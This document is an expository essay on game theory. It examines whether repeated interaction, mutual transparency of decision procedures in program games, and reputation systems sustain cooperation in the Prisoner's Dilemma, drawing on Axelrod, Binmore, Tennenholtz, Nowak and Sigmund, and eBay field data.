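# Repetition and mutual transparency as foundations for cooperation

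## The Prisoner's Dilemma and two supports for cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. One of its oldest problems is that two players who each care only about their own payoff can end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and they can foresee this and still have no reason to act differently. Theorists have found two conditions that can give them a reason. The first is repetition, in which the players expect to meet again, so each can respond later to what the other does now. The second is mutual transparency, in which each player can inspect the other's decision procedure before either acts, for instance by reading the code of a program that will play on the other's behalf. It is less clear whether these are separate foundations for cooperation or two forms of one mechanism.

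### The game

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most accounts credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation around 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

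The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each of two cooperators, and P, the punishment, to each of two defectors. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a cooperator whose partner defects. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

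| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other numbers in the same order give the same dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses 4, 3, 1 and 0. The numbers measure whatever each player wants, selfish or not, so two charities competing for one donor could face the same table. Writers on the repeated game usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

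If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting either way, so game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Row can see this from her own payoffs, without even assuming that Column is rational. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, from defecting. The difference is 1 + q, so the more confident Row is that Column will cooperate, the more she expects to gain by defecting.

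Column is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only her own. A player who switches from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. In the other three cells, at least one player can gain by switching. Either player can move from 3 to 5 under mutual cooperation, and an exploited player can move from 0 to 1. Randomising adds no further equilibrium, because defecting gives a higher payoff at every value of q.

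Flood and Dresher took their game as evidence against the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. They persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times, and the two did not settle into constant defection. In comments on a draft, John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. He also distinguished a game that lasts a known number of rounds from one that may always continue for another round, and much of the later theory depends on this distinction.

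### Feasible and minmax payoffs

Game theorists use two more notions to describe what cooperation and threats could achieve. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, defines the feasible set as the convex hull of the outcomes, which means the four points and everything between them. On a graph of Row's payoff against Column's, the hull is a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). The pair (4, 1.5) lies on its edge and results when Column always cooperates and Row defects half the time. The pair (4, 4) lies outside, so no arrangement between the players can produce it.

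A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she responds as well as possible. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q and chooses q to hurt Row as much as possible. Row's best reply is always to defect, which earns her 1 + 4q, so Column sets q to 0 and Row still gets 1. The minmax payoff is therefore 1 for each player, and no threat by the other can push a sensible player below it. A player has no reason to accept (5, 0) if she would get the 0, but she might accept (4, 1.5) even if she would get the 1.5, because that is more than 1.

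In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, a coincidence that Manea (2016) uses in *Repeated Games* to simplify proofs. Column can hurt Row most by defecting, which Column would do anyway in a single round, so punishing Row requires no extra sacrifice. In other games, punishment can hurt the punisher too, and we then have to explain why she would go through with it.

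### Why the other's action must depend on one's own

The dominance argument treats q as a constant. Column cooperates with some probability, and that probability stays put whatever Row does. Drop this assumption and the argument no longer goes through. Let a be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and b the probability that she cooperates if Row defects. Row now expects 3a from cooperating and 1 + 4b from defecting, so cooperating is better when

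3a > 1 + 4b.

If a and b are equal, cooperating never earns Row more than defecting, by the same dominance argument as before. If Column matches Row perfectly (a = 1, b = 0), cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If she matches well but imperfectly (a = 0.9, b = 0.1), cooperating earns 2.7 and defecting earns 1.4. But with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, Row should still defect, since cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting earns 2.2. With these payoffs, a must exceed b by more than a third for cooperation to be the better choice, so a weak link between the two players' actions is not enough.

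Some philosophers have argued that the players' choices can be linked even if neither player responds to the other. If Column is Row's near-copy, the two will probably choose alike, and Row might take her own cooperation as a sign that Column is cooperating too. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this superrationality, following Douglas Hofstadter, and distinguishes it from its own subject. The argument depends on whether a rational agent should care about what her choice merely indicates as well as what it causes, which decision theorists dispute. Repetition and transparency avoid this dispute because in both cases one player reacts to something it has observed about the other.

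Cooperation can still fail if Row moves first and Column sees her move before choosing. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days and who each need the other's help with the harvest. Once the first farmer has helped, the second has nothing more to gain from him. With the payoffs above, the second farmer gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by helping, so he stays at home. The first farmer foresees this and does not help either, since he would get 0 by helping and 1 by not helping. In Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security". The second farmer could make his action depend on the first farmer's, but he has no reason to, because nobody will respond to what he does.

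### A response that comes later and one that comes at once

Repetition gives the second farmer a reason to help. If there is another harvest next year, refusing today may mean he gets no help then, and the same is true of every harvest that may be followed by another. Theorists call this influence of expected future dealings on present behavior the shadow of the future. Its size depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight of the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 today, and the same payoff one round later counts as 2.43. One can also read δ as the probability that there is another round. Kovarik and colleagues note that a given pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs on either reading once the totals are on a common scale, although the payoffs players actually receive on a particular occasion can differ.

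If the second farmer were transparent, the first could see how he will decide tomorrow and help him only if he is going to return the favour. The second farmer would then have a reason to be someone who returns favours. The philosopher David Gauthier called players transparent when their intentions are completely visible to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that seeing a player's intention does not explain why anyone should expect him to carry it out once he would do better by ignoring it.

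In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses the player's action. Because the program that the other side reads is the one that acts, its owner cannot change her mind afterward. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) named the corresponding solution concept. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. His example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

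The dominance argument still holds for the two bare actions, but the players now choose among programs, and among programs "always defect" no longer dominates. It earns 5 against a program that always cooperates, but only 1 against CliqueBot, where a copy of CliqueBot would have earned 3. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a player's choice can now affect what the opponent does. They also count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, since outsiders can read these rules before dealing with the company or government that follows them.

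Repetition and transparency differ in when the other player responds to a defection. Suppose Column plays grim trigger in a repeated game, cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. If Row defects, she gets 5 in that round but at most 1 in each later round, instead of 3. Whether she gains overall depends on δ, the weight given to later rounds. Now suppose Column has submitted CliqueBot in a program game. If Row submits a program that defects, CliqueBot defects in the same round and Row gets 1, so δ plays no part in the calculation. Cooperation depends instead on the inspection, because a player whose defection has a fair chance of going undetected can still hope for the temptation payoff.

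The bad outcome, mutual defection, remains an equilibrium under both repetition and mutual transparency. If Column defects in every round regardless of what Row does, Row can do no better than to defect in every round too. Likewise, if Column's program always defects, Row's should too.

### Three positions

The most familiar position is that cooperation rests on repetition. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, modelled pairs of individuals who may or may not meet again, and combined the model with a computer tournament. They concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, do well among many other strategies and resist invasion once established. They meant this to apply to organisms from bacteria to primates, and a bacterium cannot read its neighbour's decision procedure. Humans are not much better at this. Levine (2026), in *Math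 for AI Safety*, observes that people can read each other's intentions only in part, from cues such as a voice or a face, and that they use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments believable. On this position, transparency supports cooperation only among unusual players, and the prospect of meeting again sustains it nearly everywhere else.

The opposing view is that transparency is an independent foundation for cooperation. Tennenholtz's two programs cooperate even though they have no past or future together. The argument for CliqueBot doesn't rely on a second meeting, so it is hard to see how repetition could explain the cooperation. This view becomes more relevant in practice as software handles more dealings, since other software can in principle read its code.

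A third position is that repetition and transparency are one mechanism. Tennenholtz remarked that his programs extend the ideas behind the folk theorems, the results on how many outcomes repetition can support, to games played once. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, turned strategies for the repeated game into programs for the one-shot game and proved that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. Kovarik and colleagues made the connection exact for an arrangement they call recursive joint simulation. Before acting, the players watch a simulation of their own encounter, which itself contains such simulations, and the chain has a small chance of stopping at each step. Kovarik and colleagues proved that any pair of strategies earns the same expected payoffs in this arrangement as in an infinitely repeated game. The proof covers players who observe each other's simulated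 behaviour, but not CliqueBot, which compares texts, and they say that nothing in their setting corresponds to that. For the cases the proof does not cover, the third position relies on analogy.

The positions differ most sharply over the final interaction, after which players can no longer reward or punish each other. Repetition cannot support cooperation there because it depends on later responses. Transparency apparently can, because it lets players respond to each other at once, and this is the best evidence that it is more than a form of repetition. Those who think the two are a single mechanism can reply that in recursive joint simulation, no player can tell whether she is in the real encounter or a simulation that others are watching, so from her perspective it may not be final.

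The positions also differ on what players must know. Repetition requires them to see past actions and expect future interaction, but not to know how the other player thinks. Transparency requires them to see the other player's decision procedure and be assured that it will determine that player's action. Duclaux and colleagues treat this transparency as a matter of degree. Without it, their model reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, equilibrium can sustain more cooperation as the programs learn more about each other. The mechanisms available to real players, whether people, firms or AI systems, depend on how much of this knowledge they have.

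By the folk theorems for repeated games and program games, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than the minmax payoff can be an equilibrium outcome. These pairs include steady cooperation at (3, 3), but also (4, 1.5), where Column accepts exploitation every other time because refusing would leave her with 1. An explanation of cooperation therefore has to give some reason why players would reach (3, 3) rather than (4, 1.5) or constant defection.

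## The case for repetition

The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1984) that the prospect of meeting again can make cooperation worthwhile even for egoists who do not trust each other and have no authority to turn to. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore extends the argument to people who will never meet again. He argues that strangers who cooperate in a single encounter are mostly following habits they formed in repeated dealings. If both claims hold, repetition explains most human cooperation, including much of the cooperation in one-off encounters.

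### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose both players use grim trigger. As long as neither defects, each gets R in every round. The total value of this to Row is

V = R + δR + δ²R + …

Everything after the first term is δ times the same sum, so V = R + δV, which gives V = R/(1 − δ). With R = 3 and δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30.

Now suppose Row defects in the first round. She gets T at once. Column then defects forever, and Row's best reply to that is to defect too, so she gets P in every later round. Her total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

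R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. The right-hand side equals T − δ(T − P), so the condition becomes δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Row gains 2 points once by defecting and loses 2 points in every round after that. At δ = 1/2 the later losses are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to the 2 points she gained. If mutual defection gave each player 2 points instead of 1, she would lose only 1 point a round, and δ would have to be at least 2/3. The threshold is the same if Row waits until the tenth round to defect, because the delay shrinks her gain and her losses in the same proportion.

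Column also has reason to carry out the threat. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect in every remaining round, and defecting is the best reply to that. But both would gain by agreeing to start over, and if Row expects Column to agree, the threat no longer deters her.

No other strategy that is ever the first to cooperate can resist invasion at a lower δ. Axelrod considered a population using one strategy and asked when a lone newcomer could do better by using another. In the round when the common strategy first cooperates, a newcomer who always defects gets T, and then at least P in every later round, while the natives average at most R with each other. So if δ is below (T − R)/(T − P), the newcomer does better than the natives, however they retaliate.

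If δ measures patience, few people fall below the threshold of 1/2 when rounds come close together, since someone who discounts next year's payoffs by 10 percent discounts tomorrow's by only about 0.03 percent. If δ is the probability of meeting again, a value of 1/2 means an even chance that the present meeting is the last. The expected number of meetings, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ), so grim trigger requires an average of at least two. When both patience and the chance of meeting again matter, δ is their product, so a player who counts the next payoff at 0.95 of its value and has a 0.8 chance of reaching it has a δ of 0.76.

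### Tit-for-tat

A player using grim trigger defects forever once the other player defects, so a single mistake ends cooperation. Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won Axelrod's computer tournaments.

Because tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, Row faces the same situation every time Column is about to cooperate, and whatever plan served her best the first time will serve her best again. If she is going to defect at all, she has two plans to consider. She can keep defecting, which earns her the same as it does against grim trigger and pays only if δ is below 1/2. Or she can defect, cooperate once while Column retaliates, and then defect again. This earns her T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to

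δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 2/3, while the threshold for grim trigger is 1/2. Tit-for-tat's threshold is higher because δ must be high enough to deter alternating between defection and cooperation, as well as constant defection. At δ = 0.6, for example, Row earns 7.5 by always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, 6.5 by always defecting and about 7.8 by alternating. Alternating fails against a grim trigger player, who never cooperates again after a defection. The gap between the thresholds depends on the payoffs, and with the values Oesterheld uses (4, 3, 1 and 0), both thresholds are 1/3.

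Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate also has a credibility problem. Suppose Row defects once by mistake and both players keep following the strategy. They then take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, which Axelrod calls an echo. Column gets 5/(1 − δ²) by retaliating and 3/(1 − δ) by letting the first defection pass, and the second is larger whenever δ is above 2/3. So in the range where tit-for-tat reliably deters defection, a calculating Column would rather not retaliate. This matters less if players follow tit-for-tat as a rule of thumb, and Axelrod does not assume that they calculate. His remedy for the echo is to retaliate a little less than the provocation deserves.

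Axelrod also had to explain how cooperation gets started, since a population of constant defectors is stable at every value of δ. At δ = 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among them earns 9 against a defector, because she loses the first round, while two defectors who meet earn 10 each. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. If a fraction p of a tit-for-tat player's dealings are with others like her, she averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21. A small group whose members have about 5 percent of their dealings with each other can therefore outperform the defectors around them.

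Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players, even in a cluster. The tit-for-tat players earn 30 with each other, while defectors earn 14 against them and 10 among themselves. Axelrod concluded that the evolution of cooperation has a ratchet. But cooperation can still break down, because someone who cooperates unconditionally also earns 30 in this population. Nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common, and once they are, defectors can exploit them. Binmore, citing work with Larry Samuelson, expects populations to drift for long periods among strategies that earn the same.

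### What the players can do without

Axelrod excluded the usual remedies from his version of the problem. His players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments, know in advance what the other will do on a given move, leave the interaction, or change each other's payoffs. They do not need to be altruistic or even rational, because selection or imitation can spread a successful strategy among players who do not understand why it succeeds. They do need to recognise a player they have dealt with before and remember something of what that player did, though tit-for-tat requires only the last move. Axelrod concludes that the foundation of cooperation "is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship."

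His most striking case comes from the trenches of the First World War. Between large battles, soldiers often avoided doing the enemy much harm, provided the enemy did the same. A British officer who took over a quiet sector from the French learned that the French fired two shots for every one that came over but never fired first. The generals wanted constant attrition and tried to prevent such arrangements, so no authority enforced them, and the two sides had good reason to distrust each other. But the same small units faced each other for long periods, and a unit that broke the understanding could expect the same enemy to retaliate.

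Business offers a better test, because there the prospect of future dealings varies. Axelrod cites a 1963 study by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, which found that a large manufacturer of packaging materials had no legally binding contract for two-thirds of its customers' orders. The firms relied on wanting to deal with each other again. Perhaps the most common contract dispute that businesses took to the appeal courts arose after a parent company had ended a dealer's franchise, when neither side had further business to protect. Similarly, when a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers start refusing to pay, claiming defects or late delivery.

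These cases fit the theory well, but Axelrod chose them as illustrations, and other things also change when a relationship ends. A dealer who has lost a franchise has no future with the company, but also has a large grievance against it. A customer who stops paying a failing supplier may also think the supplier can no longer afford to sue.

### Cooperation in games played once

Laboratory experiments seem to count against this account. According to Binmore, somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money, even when they will not meet the same partner again. In that case δ is effectively zero, so the theory predicts defection.

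Binmore attributes it to the habits that subjects bring with them. People spend their lives in games that repeat indefinitely, and their communities have developed social norms for playing them. A norm lasts only if it picks out a Nash equilibrium of the real-life game, such as cooperating and punishing anyone who doesn't. The way an experimenter presents a laboratory game can trigger one of these norms, and the subject then follows it even though it is not an equilibrium of that game. In *Social norms or social preferences?*, Binmore (2010) still holds that norms are best studied as devices for selecting equilibria in games that economists seldom bring into the laboratory.

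His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma of Kenya. Each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and the selfish choice is to keep one's money, so the game is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma for many players. Ensminger's research assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the Swahili word for village collections to build things like schools. Neighbours strictly enforce contributions to a real harambee. Ensminger's game had no punishment, and she suggested that the Orma contributed generously because it reminded them of the harambee.

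If subjects are following a habit that does not fit the game, they should drop it as they learn what the game rewards. Experimenters can test this by having people play many times with a new partner or group each time, which gives them experience without a shared future. Binmore reports that two independent surveys of the large experimental literature on public goods, by John Ledyard and David Sally, both found 90 percent of subjects contributing nothing by the end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, about ten trials are enough to bring players close to equilibrium.

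Binmore can also explain why behaviour in other games hardly changes with experience. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would take any positive amount, but people commonly refuse low offers, and they keep doing so over ten or so trials. Binmore points out that every possible split is a Nash equilibrium outcome. For example, if responders will refuse anything below 40 percent, proposers can do no better than offer 40 percent, and responders who never receive lower offers lose nothing by being ready to refuse them. A norm of fair division therefore survives in this game because it happens to fit an equilibrium, unlike the norm of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which wears away.

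### Other-regarding preferences

Many behavioural economists give a simpler explanation of the first-round results, which is that people care about what others get. Someone who does may not be facing a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the money payoffs form one. If Row values each point that goes to Column at two-thirds of a point to herself, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to her, as much as exploiting him, and cooperating with a defector is worth more than defecting. She then has reason to cooperate even if they will never play again and she has no view of Column's reasoning. If she values his points at only one-tenth of her own, however, she should still defect whether he cooperates or defects.

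The important question is therefore how strong people's concern for others is, and the two schools disagree about it. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and that a few will sometimes make large ones. He traces this to our ancestors' life in small bands, where nearly everyone was a relative. But he denies that such concern is strong enough to explain the cooperation that experimenters observe.

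Binmore also argues that his opponents' theories predict badly. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, and claimed to have set the strength of this dislike from ultimatum-game data and then predicted behaviour in other games. Binmore cites Avner Shaked's objection that the data gave only a range of values, so Fehr and Schmidt must have used other information to pick values within it. In experiments by Binmore and colleagues on a two-stage ultimatum game, no preference based only on the two players' money payoffs could fit the results. Preferences fitted to play in one society also do not predict play in another. In *Economic Man*, Binmore praises the field work in small-scale societies that produced this evidence but attacks the conclusions its editors drew from it.

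His opponents' best evidence concerns punishment. Binmore describes an experiment in which Fehr and Simon Gächter let players of a public goods game pay a little to make a free rider lose much more. People learned to cooperate when they had this option, whereas without it nearly everyone was contributing nothing after ten rounds. Yet a selfish player would never pay to punish someone she will not meet again. Binmore replies with a model by Jakub Steiner in which players feel only slightly angry at free riders and punish only the worst one. Each punisher pays very little because many share the cost, and nobody wants to be the worst offender, so a small departure from selfishness is enough to support full cooperation.

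Binmore makes a similar argument about experiments in which workers repay generous employers with extra effort. In his model, eight employers and nine workers are paired anonymously, and each player has a one-in-eight chance of being someone who reciprocates automatically until she sees anyone break the pattern. That chance is enough to make everyone else imitate the reciprocators until close to the end. He has to assume that some people reciprocate regardless of their interests, but not that most people like reciprocating. He suspects that everyday norms have conditioned these people more thoroughly than the rest of us.

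The decline in contributions is weaker evidence for Binmore than it first appears, because people who were willing to contribute as long as others did would also stop once they noticed free riders. Binmore quotes an American tax commissioner who said that honest taxpayers who see others cheating come to "feel like chumps", which sounds more like resentment than learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. The evidence from small-scale societies cannot settle the matter. Binmore notes that the researchers reported no data on learning, and he guesses that in most of those experiments nobody played the same game twice. His account would also be easier to test if he could say in advance which norm a given laboratory game will trigger. The harambee case is persuasive because the research assistants named the institution themselves, but few experiments provide such a clue.

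Other theorists accept that norms matter but disagree with Binmore about what sustains them. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso treat social preferences as stable dispositions and norms as specific to particular groups and contexts. They hold that people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to think they should follow it too. Such a norm could guide people in dealings that never repeat, whereas Binmore thinks punishment in later dealings has to keep the norm in place. Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms*, conclude that the two approaches are not simply complementary, partly because the approaches treat punishment so differently. If Bicchieri and Sontuoso are right, repetition may explain how a norm of cooperation arose without sustaining it now.

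## Reputation when partners change

Binmore explains cooperation between strangers as a habit carried over from dealings that repeat. But a stranger may also have a selfish reason to cooperate. If Row cheats Column and they never meet again, Column cannot retaliate. Row will have other partners, though, and they may treat her worse because of what she did to Column. For this to deter her, news or consequences of the defection must reach those later partners. Victims may start cheating others, so that defection spreads through the population until it comes back to Row. Or players may be able to look up how a new partner has behaved.

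### Defection that spreads

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to her. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied a large population whose members meet in random pairs and cannot recognise each other, so they punish indiscriminately. In the simplest version, each player cooperates until someone defects on her, then defects on everyone she meets. Her partners do the same, which is why Ellison calls the punishments "contagious".

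How patient Row must be depends on how quickly the defection comes back to her. Suppose four players form new random pairs in every round, with the standard payoffs, and Row defects in the first round. In the second round she has a one-in-three chance of meeting the same partner, who now defects too, so each gets 1. Otherwise she gets 5 from someone who has not yet met a defector. Meanwhile her first partner defects on the fourth player, and from then on all four defect. If V is the value to Row of going on from the second round, then

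V = (1/3)(1 + δV) + (2/3)(5 + δ/(1 − δ)).

Steady cooperation is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δV, which simplifies to 2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0. So δ must be at least about 0.69, whereas 1/2 is enough when Row always faces the same partner.

In a population of 1,000, Row's chance of meeting a defector in the second round is only 1 in 999. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so at least ten rounds pass before everyone defects, and for about that long Row earns more on average than she would by cooperating. A δ of about 0.93, which means that play lasts about 14 rounds on average, is still enough to deter her. Defection would take only about twice as long to spread through a million players as through a thousand, which helps to explain Ellison's finding that the equilibrium does not require excessive patience.

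Mistakes are a greater threat. Ellison found that cooperation survives small amounts of noise, but the amount it can survive depends on the size of the population. If each of 1,000 players makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, about ten of them make one in every round. Friedman and Resnick (2001) point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that in a population of a given size, cooperation approaches its full level as mistakes become rarer. But if the error rate stays fixed while the population grows, mistakes eventually occur in almost every round, and Friedman had shown that cooperation then collapses. Contagion also punishes people who did nothing wrong, because a victim retaliates against whoever she meets next.

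### Acting on a record

Kandori's other main result avoids this. If each player carries a label that the community revises systematically, the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, because partners can punish only the cheat. Biologists call cooperation based on such records indirect reciprocity, which Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, describe as "I help you and somebody else helps me."

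*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) simulates random pairs in which one member can help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other a larger benefit, b. Each player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by one when she helps and falls by one when she refuses. A strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. One simulation began with 100 players using a random mix of strategies, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each player had about 2.5 encounters per generation and left offspring in proportion to her payoff. After 166 generations, every player used k = 0, which means helping anyone who has not refused more often than she has helped. The same pair almost never met twice, so direct retaliation cannot explain the result.

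Cooperation was harder to sustain when fewer people knew the scores. In another set of simulations, about ten random onlookers saw each encounter, and only they and the recipient updated their view of the donor. Cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, but 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

Nowak and Sigmund derived an exact condition from a simpler version of the model. In this version, a player's image is good if she helped the last time she had the chance, and bad if she refused. A partner knows her image with probability q. Discriminators help everyone except those they know to have a bad image.

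Suppose everyone else is a discriminator and Row is deciding whether to help. Helping costs her c and gives her a good image, which lasts until her next decision replaces it. Whenever she needs help in the meantime, the good image gains her b if her partner knows it and makes no difference otherwise, so it is worth bq each time. Let w be the probability of another round, and suppose that Row is equally likely to be the one who needs help or the one who can give it. She can then expect to need help w/(2 − w) times before her next decision, so helping pays when

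bq × w/(2 − w) > c.

As w approaches 1, so does the fraction, and the condition becomes q > c/b, meaning that the probability of knowing a partner's record must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit.

With a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 3, q, the chance that a partner knows the record, must be above c/b, or 1/3. If partners know the record only a quarter of the time, helping returns at most 0.75, less than its cost, however long the game lasts. If they know it half the time, helping can return up to 1.5, but it is worthwhile only if w, the chance of another round, is above 0.8, which means more than five rounds on average. If they always know it, an average of more than two rounds is enough. When the same two players keep meeting and can each help the other, the grim-trigger threshold for δ is also c/b.

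The threshold assumes that nearly everyone discriminates. If some players help unconditionally, discriminators must make up more than c(2 − w)/(bwq) of the population to keep defectors out. With c = 1, b = 3, q = 1/2 and ten rounds on average, that is 81 percent. As with tit-for-tat, drift towards unconditional helping can push the share of discriminators below this level, and Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations kept cycling between cooperation and defection.

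Discriminators also harm themselves by punishing. When Row refuses to help someone with a bad image, her own image becomes bad, and the next partner who knows it will refuse her. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a more forgiving rule, under which a player keeps her good standing if she refuses someone who has lost his. But her partners then need to know whom she refused and what standing that person had. Nowak and Sigmund note that the rule is vulnerable to errors of perception.

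### The price of a good name

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much a seller's reputation is worth to her. Buyers on the auction site usually paid before the seller sent anything, so a seller could cheat them. After a sale, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. The site displayed a seller's number of positive ratings minus negative ones with every item she listed.

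One member of the research team, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000. He paired similar lots, and a random device determined which one he sold under his usual identity. He sold the other under one of seven new identities with no history. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart, with the same starting price and the same information. This removed a problem with earlier studies, in which sellers with better scores might also have had better goods or written better descriptions.

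Over 198 pairs, Swanson sold 63 percent of the lots he listed under his usual identity and 56 percent of the others. Allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 18 percent. Repeat dealings may also explain some of the premium. Former customers accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on lots under the established identity and 11 percent on the others, and Resnick and colleagues could not rule out that these customers' experience with Swanson explained some or all of the premium.

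With a premium of this size, honesty pays if a seller expects to make at least 13 more sales. If she takes $15 and sends nothing, she gains at most about $15, but if she loses her good name, she gives up $1.20 on each later sale. A dealer who lists dozens of lots a week, as Swanson did, would pass that point quickly, but someone clearing out an attic might never reach it. The calculation assumes that a single act of cheating destroys the reputation. Resnick and colleagues had no estimate of how often a seller could cheat before that happened, and in a smaller experiment with 35 pairs they found that one or two negative comments made no detectable difference to new sellers. They suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score and never opened the detailed comments.

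### Truthful reports and lasting identities

A record deters cheating only if people report truthfully. Writing feedback takes a buyer some time and mainly benefits other buyers, so selfish buyers would not bother. Yet Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay buyers left feedback, perhaps in the same spirit as saying thank you. Honest complaints are harder to obtain. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to give negative feedback when it was warranted. Users apparently feared receiving it in return. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

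The player must also expect to keep using the record. Friedman and Resnick assume that players do not know when they will leave, because a player who knew could cheat just before leaving. They cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people can sell their names when they leave, and so have a reason to keep a good name until then.

But a seller can also leave under one name and return under another. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who claimed in an online support group to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. She was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS. Such experiences make groups suspicious of newcomers, most of whom are honest.

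Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive when people can easily take new identities, but that suspicion of newcomers is then unavoidable. In their model, randomly paired players play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names at will, a cheat can return as a newcomer. One remedy is for veterans to defect against newcomers some of the time while the newcomers cooperate, a convention Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

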